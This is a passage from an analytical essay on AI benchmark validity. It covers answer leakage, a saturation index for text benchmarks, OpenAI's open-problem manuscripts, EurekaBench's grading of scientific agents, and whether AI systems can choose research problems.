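|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 54% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 24% | 80% |

A is more than twice as good at the whole task, but the test puts B well ahead.

Leaks have affected how models rank in some studies but not in others. Balepur and Rudinger's twelve models kept nearly the same order when the options no longer hinted at the answer. In the civil war studies, the leak put complex models clearly ahead of logistic regression, and most of that lead vanished after the corrections. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw when Fort gave them the function, so that test couldn't rank them.

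Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, also has mixed views of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." The article gives two examples of their influence on the field, both comparisons between methods. In 1987, a speech recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that the leading AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods, which contributed to a long slump in funding. In 2012, a neural network beat other programs by a wide margin at classifying ImageNet pictures, and the deep learning boom followed.

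The designers of both tests knew the right answers, but this did little harm because the question was which method worked better under the same conditions. A ranking can support that kind of claim, especially when the gap is wide. It can't establish how good the winner is, or whether the winner could also do a step that no system had to do.

### Whether private tests hold up better

A ranking is also useless if the scores differ by no more than chance. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks to see whether they could still separate the top five models. They divided the gap between the first and fifth scores by its standard error to get a number R, and defined a saturation index as

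exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, the calculation uses √n in place of n, the number of questions in a test. On a 400-question test with a top score of 90% and a fifth-place score of 86%, R is about 0.39 and the index is 0.86. Benchmarks with an index of 0.7 or more were classed as highly saturated, and 29 of the 60 qualified.

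If leakage were the main reason for rising scores, one would expect private benchmarks to hold up better, because the answers are much less likely to be in the training data. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private ones. They conclude that keeping questions secret isn't enough to keep a benchmark useful, and that its age and size matter more. (Part of the effect of size comes from their formula. With 10,000 questions, the same two scores would give an index of 0.47.)

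The evidence about secrecy is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private benchmarks became saturated half as often as public ones, a sample of four would contain at least two saturated ones about a quarter of the time. The study also measured how saturated the benchmarks were, not how quickly they became saturated.

Even with a larger sample, saturation would be only an indirect sign of leakage. The top models might have similar scores because they all memorised the answers, or because they can all do the task. Keeping a test secret also doesn't remove its pre-curated features. BACON's tables would have been just as helpful if nobody outside the laboratory had seen them. The finding is a reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but it doesn't show that leakage is rare.

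More encouragingly, Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. They are cautious about the cause, since the kinds of benchmark also differ in age. Still, the result suggests that knowing the answer can help someone write a harder question, for instance by ruling out shortcuts.

### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems provide much better evidence about leakage, because they have no known answer to leak. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results, and that nearly all came from one prompt to one AI agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about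 234, and solved special cases of another 27%.

A model could have learned methods and related theorems from its training data, but not a proof that didn't exist. Leakage can't explain the results unless someone had already solved many of these problems without other researchers noticing. The results also weaken any general argument that AI progress is mostly due to contaminated tests, although they don't make any particular contaminated score valid.

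The grading didn't need an answer key either. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean only checks the proof of the formal statement, so a person still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. Finding errors in the other proofs requires reading them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript and two others that depended on it.

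These problems still give the solver a lot of information. Somebody had noticed that each question was worth asking and had stated it precisely. Many open problems are conjectures, so they also include a mathematician's guess at the answer. A conjecture leaves only one bit to settle, whether it is true, if we count as we did for the pendulum columns. But the proof can take decades to find, which makes conjectures an extreme example of why bits don't measure difficulty.

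A hint in the prompt could have recommended a method, though it couldn't have contained the answer. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts, so readers can't rule this out for the rest. Constantin reports that a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

Publishing the number of attempts is just as important. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, each costing less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The October figures give a success rate of about 9% (372 out of 4,000), which Leech and colleagues contrast with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Both rates depend on which problems the company chose to try, so neither measures how often the model can solve open problems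 in general.

### Partly solved problems and paid work

Most sciences have nothing like Lean, so someone has to decide what counts as progress. In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with specialists to assemble 26 problems that scientists have only partly solved, such as why Antarctic ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. An AI agent gets some background, a set of puzzling observations and a simulator for running experiments, and has to propose a mechanism that explains the observations.

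The grading has three parts. The mechanism must respect basic facts of the field, or its combined score is zero. It also has to predict new measurements, and judges decide whether it can answer a list of questions about scientific insights, of which there are 306 in total:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Human scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | 47.4% | 47.4% | 48.8% |
| Insight questions | 42.4% | 29.4% | 69.7% |
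| Combined score | 29.8% | 28.7% | 63.7% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the agents predict nearly as well as scientists but understand much less. The claim about prediction is well supported, but the claim about understanding is less certain because the designers drew the insight questions partly from what human scientists had already found. This gave the human solutions an advantage on those questions, and an agent that discovered something else of value got no credit for it. The agents also had four hours for each problem, while the human score reflects all the progress scientists have made so far.

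The grading helped the agents in another way. The judges were AI models that could use the simulator to work out what a mechanism implied. Without the simulator, they gave Claude Fable 5.1 22.7% on the insight questions instead of 42.4%, so nearly half of its credit depended on the judges having that tool. Unusually, this help came after the agent had finished.

The researchers also gave Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions at the start. This raised the insight part of its combined score by 32.5 points on a neuroscience problem and 15.8 points on a fusion reactor problem. General advice that a good mechanism should be useful for future research raised it by 10.0 and 7.9 points, so the specific questions added about 22 and 8 points more than the general advice. Two problems are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result fits the earlier cases, in which naming what mattered often helped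 most. Geng and colleagues call this an unnatural setting, since scientists who meet a puzzling observation don't yet know what insights its explanation will bring.

Partly solved problems can also leak. The designers blocked the agents' access to the original research, but they acknowledge that some of it may be in the models' training data.

The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from paid freelance work and counts how often an AI agent's result is at least as good as a professional's. The client normally decides what to ask for before the finished product exists, so there is less reason to suspect that hindsight shaped the request than that it shaped BACON's tables. But the agent doesn't have to decide what to make, because the client already has, and graders can use the professional's version as a standard. A high score would be good evidence that agents can carry out commissions, but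 much weaker evidence that they can decide what a business needs.

People choose the question in all of these tests. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, find the same pattern in well-known achievements of AI in science, where people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. Their main example is the search for a solid material to carry charge in batteries. An AI system can propose materials with almost any property researchers request, but the researchers have to judge whether the field most needs better conductivity, better stability or easier manufacturing.

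Bisht and colleagues go further and argue that this division of labour follows from how developers build current systems, so larger models alone won't change it. The division is weak evidence for that claim, because people would have chosen the problems in these projects even if the systems could have chosen them. Testing directly whether systems can choose problems would be difficult, because the test's designers would need an answer key listing which problems were worth working on, and a field often learns that only years later.
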